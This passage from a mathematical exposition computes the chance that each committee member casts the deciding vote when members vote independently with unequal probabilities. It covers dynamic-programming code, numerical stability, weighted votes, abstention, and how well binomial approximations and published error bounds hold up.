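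For the 0.7 member of the running committee, the two earlier members (0.9 and 0.8) cast zero, one or two yes votes with probabilities 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72. For the two later members (0.6 and 0.5), the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The pivot probability is 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.280.

One pass from the right produces every R_i, and one pass from the left produces every L_i:

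```
def add(d, x):
    return [(1 - x) * a + x * b for a, b in zip(d + [0.0], [0.0] + d)]

def pivots(p, q):
    right = [[1.0]]
    for x in reversed(p):
        right.append(add(right[-1], x))
    left, out = [1.0], []
    for i, x in enumerate(p):
        r = right[len(p) - 1 - i]
        out.append(sum(a * r[q - 1 - k] for k, a in enumerate(left)
                       if 0 <= q - 1 - k < len(r)))
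        left = add(left, x)
    return out
```

Under simple majority, the two passes and the final sums take about 3.5n² operations, or 3.5 million for 1,000 members. Like adding members one at a time, this method avoids cancellation, so even tiny pivot probabilities are accurate. However, the program has to store all the right-hand rows, about n²/2 numbers, which take 1.6 GB of memory for 20,000 members.

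The third procedure starts from the finished distribution of S and removes one member from it. Write f(k) for P(S = k) and f(−i)(k) for P(S(−i) = k). Solving the rule for adding a member, f(k) = (1 − p_i) f(−i)(k) + p_i f(−i)(k − 1), for f(−i)(k) gives

f(−i)(k) = [f(k) − p_i f(−i)(k − 1)] / (1 − p_i)

The recursion starts from f(−i)(0) = f(0)/(1 − p_i) and continues up to k = q − 1. For the member with p_i = 0.9, f(−i)(0) = 0.0012/0.1 = 0.012, f(−i)(1) = (0.0214 − 0.9 × 0.012)/0.1 = 0.106, and f(−i)(2) = (0.1274 − 0.9 × 0.106)/0.1 = 0.320.

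The subtraction in this procedure can amplify errors. An error of e in the value for k − 1 adds an error of −e × p_i/(1 − p_i) to the value for k. For the 0.9 member, each step multiplies the size of the error by nine. Rounding the distribution of S to three decimals gives 0.001, 0.021, 0.127, 0.327, 0.371 and 0.151. From these values, the upward recursion gives 0.010, 0.120 and 0.190, but the last should be 0.320. With one member at 0.99 and forty at 0.5, the upward recursion can return values far above 1 for the 0.99 member, even in double precision.

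The cure for p_i above one half is to run from the top down. Solving the same equation for its other unknown gives

f(−i)(k − 1) = [f(k) − (1 − p_i) f(−i)(k)] / p_i

starting from f(−i)(n − 1) = f(n)/p_i. Each step now multiplies an inherited error by (1 − p_i)/p_i, which is 1/9 for the 0.9 member. From the same three-decimal figures, the downward recursion gives 0.168, 0.394 and 0.3196. At p_i = 0.5 the multiplier is 1 in both directions, so errors accumulate but do not grow. The downward version also copes with a member who is certain to vote yes, for whom the upward formula would divide by zero.

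Choosing the right direction keeps the absolute error small, but the relative error can still be large. For a member who votes yes with probability 0.6, with 29 colleagues at 0.99 and a quota of 16, the pivot probability is 6.7 × 10^−21. An error of 10^−16 at the top of the table shrinks by a third at each of fourteen steps, to about 3 × 10^−19, which is still about fifty times the pivot probability. Building from both ends avoids this problem.

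Removal takes about 3n² operations for the whole committee, including the initial distribution, so it saves little time over building from both ends. However, it needs only one stored distribution. It can also revise a single estimate quickly, by removing the member using the old probability and adding them back using the new one.

Psychometricians face the same task when they fit the Rasch model, which gives each test question its own difficulty. For each coalition size, the sum over coalitions of the product of their members' odds is an elementary symmetric function. Its derivative with respect to one member's odds is the sum for coalitions one member smaller, with that member left out. *A new algorithm for computing elementary symmetric functions* (1991) calls these functions and their derivatives notoriously difficult to evaluate, and computes them by divide and conquer.

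### The running committee and two checks

All three procedures give the following pivot probabilities for a quota of three. The last two columns show each probability multiplied by the member's chance of voting yes and of voting no, respectively.

| Member | Pivot probability | p_i × pivot | (1 − p_i) × pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.320 | 0.288 | 0.032 |
| 0.8 | 0.305 | 0.244 | 0.061 |
| 0.7 | 0.280 | 0.196 | 0.084 |
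| 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.2144 | 0.1072 | 0.1072 |
| Sum | 1.3644 | 0.9822 | 0.3822 |

The product p_i × pivot is how much the chance of passing would fall if member i became certain to vote no, and (1 − p_i) × pivot is how much it would rise if member i became certain to vote yes. The 0.9 member has the largest pivot probability, but a supporter of the motion with time to win over one colleague should choose the 0.5 member. Persuading that member could add 0.107 to the chance of passing, compared with 0.032 for the 0.9 member, who is already likely to vote yes.

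The column sums provide two checks:

Σ p_i × pivot_i = q × P(S = q)

Σ (1 − p_i) × pivot_i = (n − q + 1) × P(S = q − 1)

Here 3 × 0.3274 = 0.9822 and 3 × 0.1274 = 0.3822, which agree with the table. Each identity computes an expected number of pivotal members in two ways. Because i's vote is independent of the others, p_i × pivot_i is the probability that i votes yes and is pivotal, so the left side of the first identity is the expected number of pivotal yes voters. Yes voters are pivotal only when the motion passes with exactly q votes, and then all q of them are. The second identity does the same for no voters, who are pivotal only when the motion fails by one vote, and then all n − q + 1 of them are.

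Together, the identities catch any single wrong pivot probability. They also catch two pivot probabilities swapped by mistake, unless the two are equal and the swap changes nothing. They cannot catch a wrong input. If 0.7 is mistyped as 0.07 everywhere, both sides of each identity change together and the checks still pass.

### Supermajority quotas

A higher quota changes only the entry to read. The running committee's pivot probabilities for quotas of four and five are the chances that the others cast exactly three and exactly four yes votes:

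| Member | Quota 3 | Quota 4 | Quota 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.168 |
| 0.8 | 0.305 | 0.417 | 0.189 |
| 0.7 | 0.280 | 0.438 | 0.216 |
| 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.451 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.2144 | 0.4404 | 0.3024 |
| Chance of passing | 0.850 | 0.5226 | 0.1512 |

The ranking of members by pivot probability nearly reverses at a quota of four and reverses completely under unanimity, because it depends on where the quota lies relative to the expected number of yes votes. Under unanimity, member i's pivot probability is the product of the others' probabilities of voting yes, or 0.1512/p_i, so the member least likely to vote yes is the most likely to be pivotal.

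A voting rule stated as a fraction must first be converted to a whole number of votes. In a committee of six, "at least two thirds" means a quota of four, but "more than two thirds" means five, so the pivot probabilities differ.

### Even committees and tie-breaks

A committee with an even number of members can tie. If a tie means that the motion fails, the quota is n/2 + 1 and nothing else changes. If a coin flip settles ties, a member's vote can turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, and each of these is worth half an outcome. The chance of passing when i votes yes minus the chance when i votes no is then

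½ [P(S(−i) = n/2 − 1) + P(S(−i) = n/2)]

If the running committee has only its first four members and a fair coin breaks ties, the 0.9 member's colleagues cast exactly one yes vote with probability 0.188 and exactly two with probability 0.452. The member's pivot probability is half the sum, 0.320. This is the same as in the full committee, because the coin has the same effect as a fifth member with probability 0.5, whose vote matters only when the other four tie. The other three members also keep their pivot probabilities of 0.305, 0.280 and 0.245, and the coin decides the vote with probability 0.2144.

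Many committees instead give the chair a casting vote. Suppose the 0.9 member chairs the committee of four and always breaks a tie the way they voted. The chair then decides the outcome whenever the other three cast one or two yes votes, which has probability 0.188 + 0.452 = 0.640. The casting vote doubles the chair's pivot probability and lowers those of the other members.

### Unequal vote weights

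The casting vote is equivalent to giving the chair two votes and every other member one, with a quota of three out of five. For weighted votes, replace the number of yes votes by the total weight behind yes. If member i has weight w_i, and W(−i) is the yes weight among the others, the motion needs i exactly when the others fall short by no more than w_i:

pivot_i = P(q − w_i ≤ W(−i) ≤ q − 1)

When all weights equal 1, this window shrinks to the single value q − 1. In the committee with the casting vote, the 0.8 member is pivotal when the others' yes votes have a total weight of exactly two. This happens if only the chair votes yes (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108) or if only the two ordinary colleagues do (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042), so the member's pivot probability is 0.150. The pivot probabilities of the 0.7 and 0.6 members are 0.120 and 0.110. Under the coin flip, each of the three had a pivot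 probability of 0.250.

The distribution of the total weight is the generalized Poisson-binomial. *An Algorithm for Computing the Distribution Function of the Generalized Poisson-Binomial Distribution* defines it for members who each contribute one of two arbitrary values, one for yes and another for no, and mentions a voter with two votes as an example. Adding members one at a time still works if a yes vote moves probability up by w_i places instead of one:

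P(W = x) with member i = (1 − p_i) × P(W = x) without i + p_i × P(W = x − w_i) without i

Building from both ends carries over too. Each member now needs a sum over a window of w_i totals.

Weights can be misleading about influence. Gelman and colleagues give the example of four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where a majority requires 15 of the 29 votes. Any two of the three larger voters have at least 15 votes together, but any one of them and the smallest have at most 14. The voter with 2 votes therefore never affects the outcome, and the other three are interchangeable under the rule, as if the weights were 1, 1, 1 and 0.

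Give these voters probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the same order. Each of the three larger voters is pivotal when exactly one of the other two large voters says yes:

| Weight | p_i | Others' weight must lie in | Pivot probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 3 to 14 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 6 to 14 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 9 to 14 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 |
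| 2 | 0.6 | 13 to 14 | 0 |

The differences among the first three come entirely from the probabilities, since the rule treats them alike. The smallest voter's zero comes from the rule, because no subset of 12, 9 and 6 adds up to 13 or 14. Changing the probabilities cannot alter it, but changing the quota can. If 14 votes were enough, the smallest voter would be pivotal whenever the largest was the only other member to vote yes, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. Domènech and colleagues prove that a voter who can make a difference to at least one coalition has a positive value if every other voter's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

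The two checking identities do not hold for unequal weights, because a coalition can exceed the quota by several votes and still contain pivotal members. The straight line from the start of this section gives another check, since P(W(−i) ≥ q) + p_i × pivot_i must equal the probability of passing for every voter. In the four-voter example, the sums 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.38, 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.34, 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.26 and 0.902 + 0 all equal 0.902.

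Gelman and colleagues regard such paradoxes as a feature of very small bodies. In the US Electoral College, where they count weights from 3 to 54 in a total of 538, a state's power is nearly proportional to its weight if every state votes by coin flip, and the straight-line approximation is within 10% for every state. With unequal probabilities, though, two states of equal weight can have quite different pivot probabilities.

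Research on power indices, which measure influence under the voting rule alone, offers several methods for removing one voter from a weighted total. Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, reduced the work of finding every voter's Banzhaf index from order n²q to order nq. The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which a voter is decisive, which amounts to setting every p_i to one half. Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming*, build the table of coalition counts once and subtract each voter from it, starting from whichever end of the table is closer to the quota. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, divide the generating function by one voter's factor and reach order n + q log q for all voters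 together.

Two of Kakimura and Terai's shortcuts fail when probabilities differ. The first is starting from either end of the table, which is safe when every probability is one half because coalition counts are whole numbers and the error multiplier p_i/(1 − p_i) is exactly 1. With unequal probabilities, p_i must determine the starting end, even if the other end is closer. The second is computing one index per distinct weight. Here, two voters share a result only if both their weights and their probabilities match. Their observation that removing a voter of weight w takes only about q/w steps still helps, because it means errors have fewer chances to grow for heavy voters.

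The amount of computation depends on the total weight as well as the number of voters. The Fourier program for the generalized Poisson-binomial took less than five minutes for 10,000 voters with a total weight range of one million. Shareholder votes can involve far larger weights, so it helps to divide out any common factor first. If there are only a few voters, a program can store just the totals that some coalition reaches. For example, four shareholders produce at most sixteen totals, however many shares they own.

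### Abstention

If the rule requires a fixed number of yes votes, such as a majority of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no. The calculation stays the same as long as p_i is the probability that member i votes yes.

Under the common rule that a motion passes when yes votes outnumber no votes, an abstention lies halfway between the two, and the quantity to track is the margin D, yes votes minus no votes. Each member moves it by +1, 0 or −1. Suppose that member j votes yes with probability y_j, votes no with probability x_j and abstains with probability a_j. Then

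P(D = d) with member j = y_j × P(D = d − 1) without j + a_j × P(D = d) without j + x_j × P(D = d + 1) without j

The table runs from −n to n, and both recomputing and building from two ends work as before.

Whether a member is pivotal now depends on which two votes are compared. Let D(−i) be the number of yes votes minus no votes among the other members, and suppose ties fail. The motion passes if member i votes yes and D(−i) is at least 0, abstains and D(−i) is at least 1, or votes no and D(−i) is at least 2. Voting yes instead of abstaining therefore changes the outcome when D(−i) = 0, and abstaining instead of voting no changes it when D(−i) = 1. Voting yes instead of no changes it in both cases.

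Suppose the 0.5 member of the running committee abstains with probability 0.2 and otherwise votes yes or no with probability 0.4 each. The 0.9 member faces a margin of 0 with probability 0.256 and a margin of 1 with probability 0.0904. Changing the 0.9 member's vote from no to yes therefore decides the outcome with probability 0.3464, compared with 0.320 when nobody abstains.

The same method applies to elections between two candidates. A homework problem in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) describes a voter who has just voted in a state of two million people, each of whom votes for each candidate with probability 0.4 and stays home with probability 0.2. The vote affects the result if the others are tied or if the voter's candidate is one vote behind. The margin among the others has mean 0 and variance 2,000,000 × 0.8 = 1.6 million, so its standard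 deviation is about 1,265. The local normal approximation gives a combined probability of 2 × 0.3989/1,265, or about 0.00063, for the two cases. If a coin flip settles ties, the vote raises the candidate's chance of winning by one half in either case, so voting instead of staying home raises the overall chance by about 0.0003.

The chance of affecting the result is very sensitive to the input probabilities. Changing them from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.401 and 0.399 moves the expected margin to 4,000 votes, more than three standard deviations from zero, and reduces that chance by a factor of about 150.

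When all voters have the same probabilities, one can also draw the number of people who turn out first and then consider how their votes split. Meir and Ghalme (2025) calculate pivot probabilities this way in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*. For simplicity, they treat a voter as pivotal only in an exact tie, since the other case, a margin of 1, makes a negligible difference in large electorates. But it matters in a committee, where it contributed 0.0904 of the 0.3464 above.

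The margin is not enough if the rule also depends on how many people voted, as a quorum does. The pivot probability then depends on the joint distribution of yes votes, no votes and abstentions, which is the Poisson multinomial distribution. *The Poisson Multinomial Distribution and Its Applications* (Lin, Wang and Hong, 2022) computes it with a multidimensional Fourier transform, a normal approximation or simulation, and applies it to voting probabilities. For a committee of ordinary size, it is enough to add members one at a time to a two-way table of yes and no counts. The table has about n²/2 entries, so the whole calculation takes on the order of n³ operations.

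## When the average probability is a safe substitute

The binomial distribution needs only the size of the committee and the average probability p̄. Anyone who knows every p_i can compute the exact distribution in three lines of code, so the binomial is useful mainly when only an average is available, say from a committee's past record, or when a formula has to stay simple.

A binomial with the average probability has the correct mean, but its variance is too large by Σ(p_i − p̄)². (That holds for independent votes. Dependent votes can vary more than the binomial.) For the running committee, with p̄ = 0.7, the two distributions are:

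| Yes votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0012 | 0.0214 | 0.1274 | 0.3274 | 0.3714 | 0.1512 |
| Binomial | 0.0024 | 0.0284 | 0.1323 | 0.3087 | 0.3602 | 0.1681 |

The binomial puts too little probability on three and four yes votes, the totals closest to the mean of 3.5, and too much on all the others. With a quota of three, the motion's chance of passing is 0.837 under the binomial, while the true chance is 0.850.

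### Hoeffding's inequalities

Hoeffding proved in 1956 that something like this happens in every committee. Let B be a binomial total with the same number of members and the same average probability as S. Then

P(S ≤ k) ≤ P(B ≤ k) for k ≤ n·p̄ − 1

P(S ≤ k) ≥ P(B ≤ k) for k ≥ n·p̄

The probability of a range from b to c is P(S ≤ c) − P(S ≤ b − 1). If the mean lies between b and c, the first term is at least as large as under the binomial with the same mean, and the second is no larger. The range is therefore at least as likely as under the binomial, and more likely unless all the p_i are equal or the range covers every total from 0 to n. In the running committee, the probability of three or four yes votes is 0.699, compared with 0.669 under the binomial. Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, applies the result to the accuracy of majorities.

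A pivot probability is the probability of a single total, q − 1. A range consisting of only that total contains the others' mean only if the mean is exactly q − 1. In that case, the binomial gives the lowest pivot probability possible for that mean. For example, suppose the 100 other members cast a mean of 50 yes votes, and a member is pivotal when exactly 50 of them vote yes. The binomial gives 0.080, which is the minimum. The maximum is 1, which occurs when 50 of the others are certain to vote yes and 50 are certain to vote no.

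If the mean differs from q − 1, the inequalities don't determine the direction of the error, but another of Hoeffding's results limits its size. For a given mean, the highest and lowest values of any such probability occur in committees where some members are certain to vote yes, some are certain to vote no, and the rest share one probability, so there are only a few arrangements to check. The four colleagues of the 0.9 member average 0.65, and six arrangements fit that average. Among them, the chance of exactly two yes votes ranges from 0.300, with one certain opponent and three members at 0.867, to 0.490, with two certain supporters and two members at 0.3. The binomial gives 0.311 and the true value is 0.320. For the 0.5 member, whose colleagues average 0.75, the possible values run from 0 to 0.25. In a small committee, the average alone therefore limits a pivot probability only loosely.

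Hoeffding compares unequal members with equal ones, and Gleser (1975), in a third paper titled *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, compares more unequal committees with less unequal ones. If repeated averaging among members turns one set of probabilities into another, the original set gives lower cumulative probabilities for totals at least two below the mean and higher ones for totals at least two above it. Boland and Proschan (1982), in *The reliability of k out of n systems*, covered some cases nearer the mean. When every p_i is at least (q − 1)/(n − 1), averaging any two members can only lower the chance of passing, and when every p_i is at most (q − 1)/(n − 1), it can only raise it. In the running committee the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5, which every member meets. Replacing the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 with their average, 0.7, lowers the chance of passing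 from 0.850 to 0.839, and doing the same with 0.8 and 0.6 lowers it further to the binomial's 0.837.

### Moving two members apart

A short calculation shows where the extra probability near the mean comes from. Pick two members, i and l, and let T be the number of yes votes among everyone else. Splitting P(S = k) by how i and l vote gives

P(S = k) = p_i p_l P(T = k − 2) + [p_i(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_i)] P(T = k − 1) + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_l) P(T = k)

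Collecting terms turns this into

P(S = k) = P(T = k) + (p_i + p_l)[P(T = k − 1) − P(T = k)] + p_i p_l × D(k)

where D(k) = P(T = k) − 2P(T = k − 1) + P(T = k − 2)

D(k) is the second difference of T's distribution. It is negative where the distribution bends downwards, as around a peak, and positive where it bends upwards, as in the tails. If p_i and p_l change while their sum stays fixed, only the last term changes, so P(S = k) changes by D(k) times the change in p_i p_l. For a fixed sum, p_i p_l is largest when the two probabilities are equal, and a gap of d between them lowers it by d²/4. Moving two members' probabilities apart therefore raises P(S = k) near the peak and lowers it in the tails.

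Two such steps turn the example committee into five members at 0.7. Averaging the 0.9 and 0.5 members raises the product of their probabilities from 0.45 to 0.49, and averaging the 0.8 and 0.6 members raises theirs from 0.48 to 0.49.

| Yes votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from averaging 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.00096 | 0.00560 | 0.00400 | −0.01520 | −0.00880 | 0.01344 |
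| Change from averaging 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.00027 | 0.00135 | 0.00090 | −0.00350 | −0.00245 | 0.00343 |
| Binomial minus exact | 0.00123 | 0.00695 | 0.00490 | −0.01870 | −0.01125 | 0.01687 |

The members other than the two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 cast one, two or three yes votes with probabilities 0.188, 0.452 and 0.336. The second difference of these probabilities is 0.336 − 0.904 + 0.188 = −0.380. Replacing 0.9 and 0.5 with their average, 0.7, raises the product of the two members' probabilities by 0.04, so the probability of exactly three yes votes changes by 0.04 × (−0.380) = −0.0152.

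The signs run plus, minus, plus in every committee because the Poisson-binomial is a Pólya frequency sequence. By the definition in *First passage locations for two-dimensional lattice random walks and the bell-shape* (2025), convolving such a sequence with another never adds sign changes. The second difference is the convolution of T's distribution with the sequence 1, −2, 1, which changes sign twice, so D(k) changes sign at most twice. It is positive at both ends and sums to zero, so it must be negative somewhere in between. *Two-sided bell-shaped sequences* (Kwaśnicki and Wszoła, 2024) defines a bell shape by the general version of this property, that the nth difference changes sign n times.

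When many pairs move, the middle block can have different boundaries for each pair. The exact probability still exceeds the binomial's on one unbroken block of totals and falls below it on either side, because the full form of Newton's inequality implies that the ratio P(S = k)/P(B = k) is log-concave.

The calculation also yields a better substitute. However one pairs the members, the products rise by ½Σ(p_j − p̄)² in total on the way to equality, and the second differences along the way resemble those of a binomial with n − 2 members. So

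P(S = k) ≈ b_n(k) − ½Σ(p_j − p̄)² × [b_{n−2}(k) − 2b_{n−2}(k − 1) + b_{n−2}(k − 2)]

where b_m(k) is the binomial probability of k yes votes from m members at p̄. Čekanavičius and Roos (2005), in *Compound binomial approximations*, give this as the start of a longer expansion due to Roos. It needs only the average and the spread of the probabilities. For exactly three yes votes in the running committee it gives 0.3087 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.3262, against the true 0.3274.

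### The one-standard-deviation rule

In a larger committee the normal density shows where the changeover falls. The chance that the others cast exactly q − 1 yes votes is about φ(x)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the others' total and x is the distance from their mean to q − 1, measured in standard deviations. Unequal probabilities keep the mean in place and make σ smaller. With the distance in votes held constant, the derivative of φ(x)/σ with respect to σ is

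(x² − 1)φ(x)/σ²

This is negative when x is between −1 and 1. So inequality raises the pivot probability when the others' mean is within about one standard deviation of q − 1, and lowers it when the mean is further away. A bell curve switches from bending downwards to bending upwards one standard deviation from its mean, which is the change of sign in D(k).

Two examples with 100 other members show how large the effect can be. In both, a member is pivotal if exactly 50 of the others vote yes.

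- Half of the others vote yes with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The mean is 50, and σ is 3 instead of the binomial's 5. The pivot probability is 0.134, while the binomial gives 0.080.
- Half vote yes with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. The mean is 60, and σ is 3.87 instead of 4.90. The pivot probability is 0.0036, while the binomial gives 0.0103.

In the second committee, the binomial overstates the chance of a decisive vote almost threefold. Ten votes from the mean is 2.0 standard deviations under the binomial but 2.6 under the true distribution, and a normal curve falls steeply between those two points.

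To judge the error in other cases, let δ be the share of the binomial variance that the differences between members remove:

δ = Σ(p_j − p̄)² / (n·p̄(1 − p̄)) = 1 − Var(S)/(n·p̄(1 − p̄))

Here n, p̄ and S refer to the other members when the aim is a pivot probability. If x now measures the distance in binomial standard deviations, dividing one normal density by the other gives

true probability / binomial probability ≈ exp(−δx²/(2(1 − δ)))/√(1 − δ)

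The next table gives this ratio for several values of δ. The second column shows the corresponding standard deviation of the members' probabilities around an average of 0.5.

| δ | Spread of the p_j | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

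For the two committees of 100, the formula gives ratios of 1.67 and 0.36, and the true ratios are 1.68 and 0.35. When the spread is large, the changeover falls between the true standard deviation and the binomial one. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 3.8 votes from the mean.

As a rule of thumb, the binomial is safe when δ is at most 0.1 and the others' mean is within one and a half standard deviations of q − 1. The error is then at most about 7%, not counting the extra error in small committees. Committees whose members' probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7 usually meet the condition on δ, but those with firm supporters and firm opponents do not. Further out in the tails, the binomial can be inaccurate even when δ is small, so it poorly estimates the chance that one vote decides a lopsided contest.

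### Who is most pivotal

The binomial also gives every member the same pivot probability, and in a small committee this defect matters more than the error in the variance. For the running committee with a quota of three, that probability is 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.2646. The true values run from 0.2144 for the 0.5 member to 0.320 for the 0.9 member. The binomial is therefore 23% too high for the 0.5 member and 17% too low for the 0.9 member, although it is only 3% below the average of the five true values.

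Let T again be the number of yes votes among everyone except i and l. Then

pivot_i = p_l P(T = q − 2) + (1 − p_l) P(T = q − 1)

The formula for pivot_l is the same with p_i in place of p_l. Subtracting one from the other leaves

pivot_i − pivot_l = (p_l − p_i) × H, where H = P(T = q − 2) − P(T = q − 1)

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) derive this identity in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* to find which distribution of competence makes a majority most accurate. Boland and Proschan had used it seven years earlier for machines with redundant parts. H depends on neither p_i nor p_l, and it determines how the chance of passing responds when two members' probabilities change together.

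For the 0.9 and 0.5 members under simple majority, T counts the votes of the 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 members. H is P(T = 1) − P(T = 2) = 0.188 − 0.452 = −0.264, so (0.5 − 0.9) × (−0.264) = 0.1056. This equals the gap between the two members' pivot probabilities, 0.320 and 0.2144.

When H is negative, the member more likely to vote yes is the more pivotal of the two. This happens when the remaining members are more likely to cast q − 1 yes votes than q − 2, as is typical when a motion is expected to pass. The strongest supporter is then the most pivotal, because that member's colleagues are the least supportive and so the closest to an even split. When the motion is expected to fail, H is positive and the strongest opponent is the most pivotal.

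Boland and Proschan's threshold, (q − 1)/(n − 1), gives the sign of H in many committees. For any pair of voters, H is zero or negative if everyone else's probability is at least the threshold, and zero or positive if everyone else's is at most the threshold. For simple majority with n odd, the threshold is one half, so if no voter's probability is below one half, the ranking by pivot probability matches the ranking by p_i.

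Between these cases, H can have different signs for different pairs. With a quota of four, the running committee's threshold is 0.75, and some members' probabilities are above it and others below. For the 0.9 and 0.5 members, H is 0.452 − 0.336 = 0.116, so the 0.5 member is more pivotal. For the 0.6 and 0.5 members, T counts the 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 members and H is 0.398 − 0.504 = −0.106, so the 0.6 member is more pivotal. This is why the ranking at a quota of four was almost the reverse of the ranking at three.

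Most of the binomial's error disappears if each member gets a separate binomial, with the average probability of that member's own colleagues. That average is (n·p̄ − p_i)/(n − 1), so it requires only p̄ and the member's own p_i. Adding the correction for spread brings the values closer still:

| Member | Exact | One binomial for all | Colleagues' average | With correction for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
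| 0.9 | 0.320 | 0.2646 | 0.3105 | 0.3197 |
| 0.8 | 0.305 | 0.2646 | 0.2888 | 0.3026 |
| 0.7 | 0.280 | 0.2646 | 0.2646 | 0.2776 |
| 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.2646 | 0.2385 | 0.2471 |
| 0.5 | 0.2144 | 0.2646 | 0.2109 | 0.2141 |

In a committee of a hundred, leaving oneself out moves the average by less than 0.01, but even that can matter in the tails.

The last row also shows that the one-standard-deviation rule is rough in small committees. The 0.5 member's colleagues have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.84. Since the mean is more than one standard deviation from q − 1 = 2, the rule predicts that inequality lowers the pivot probability, but the exact value is higher than the binomial's. D(k) is calculated for the committee with two colleagues removed, and its centre is at q − 2. The more careful test therefore also removes two average colleagues and compares the mean of the rest with q − 2.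 Here that mean is 1.5, which is 0.5 from q − 2 = 1 and within one standard deviation (0.61), so the test correctly predicts that inequality raises the pivot probability.

### Bounds on the error

A proven bound on the overall error is available too. Ehm (1991), in *Binomial approximation to the Poisson binomial distribution*, bounded the total variation distance between S and the binomial:

distance ≤ [1 − p̄^(n+1) − (1 − p̄)^(n+1)] / [(n + 1)p̄(1 − p̄)] × Σ(p_i − p̄)²

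For the running committee this is 0.8816/1.26 × 0.10 = 0.070. The actual distance is 0.030, the absolute value of the sum of the two negative entries in the earlier table. By the same measure, the binomial is closer to the true distribution than the continuity-corrected normal (0.045) and far closer than the Poisson (0.31). Tang and Tang deduce from a theorem of Choi and Xia (2002) that the binomial is always closer than the Poisson once the mean is at least 6 and the committee is large enough. With a mean of 10, 25 members are enough.

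Zacharovas (2018), in *The estimate of χ² distance between binomial and generalized binomial distributions*, rewrites Ehm's bound in terms of δ. The bound is δ times n/(n + 1) times the expression in square brackets, so for a large committee it is close to δ. This bound is loose, since Roos showed that for small δ and a large committee the distance approaches δ/√(2πe), or about 0.242δ. Čekanavičius and Roos also note that the distance is small only if δ is small, so a larger committee does not by itself make the binomial more accurate. If half the members vote yes with probability 1/2 and half with probability 1/3, δ is 1/35 whether there are twenty members or twenty thousand, and the distance settles near 0.007 as the committee grows.

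The accuracy of a pivot probability depends on the error in the probability of a single vote total. According to the same expansion, the largest error of this kind is about δ/2 times the height of the binomial's peak, or δ/(2√(2πn·p̄(1 − p̄))). For the vote total of the committee in the running example, the formula gives 0.0185, and the largest error in the first table is 0.0187.

Čekanavičius, Peköz and colleagues (2009), in *A three-parameter binomial approximation*, remove the persistent error by changing the number of trials. They approximate S by a fixed number s of yes votes plus a binomial with m trials and probability p*, and choose the three numbers to match the mean, variance and skewness as closely as whole numbers allow. With λ_r = Σp_i^r, the ideal values are

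p* = (λ_2 − λ_3)/(λ_1 − λ_2), m = (λ_1 − λ_2)/(p*(1 − p*)), s = λ_1 − m·p*

Both m and s are then rounded down, and p* is adjusted to preserve the mean. For the 100 members at 0.9 and 0.1, p* = 0.5, m = 36 and s = 32, with no rounding needed. That body therefore behaves much like 32 certain supporters, 32 certain opponents and 36 people tossing coins. The approximation gives a 0.132 chance of exactly 50 yes votes, against the true 0.134. For the members at 0.9 and 0.3, the approximation is 31 certain yes votes plus 60 trials at 0.483, and its chance of exactly 50 yes votes matches the true value of 0.0036.

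If the p_i stay away from 0 and 1, the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the error in the probability of any single total shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2). The approximation is unsuitable for very small committees because rounding causes too much error. For the committee in the running example, the ideal values m = 4.22 and s = 0.72 become 4 and 0. The approximation then assigns probability 0 to a unanimous yes vote, although the true probability is 0.15.

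### A ceiling on any pivot probability

The binomial can be too low as well as too high, so it is useful to have an upper limit that holds for all independent members. Baillon, Cominetti and Vaisman (2008), in *A sharp uniform bound for the distribution of sums of Bernoulli trials*, proved that

P(S = j) ≤ 0.4688/σ

for every total j and every set of probabilities. A pivot probability is therefore at most 0.4688 divided by the standard deviation of the others' total, whatever the quota. For the 0.9 member of the running committee, σ is 0.927 and the ceiling is 0.506. The member's pivot probability is highest at a quota of four, where it is 0.394.

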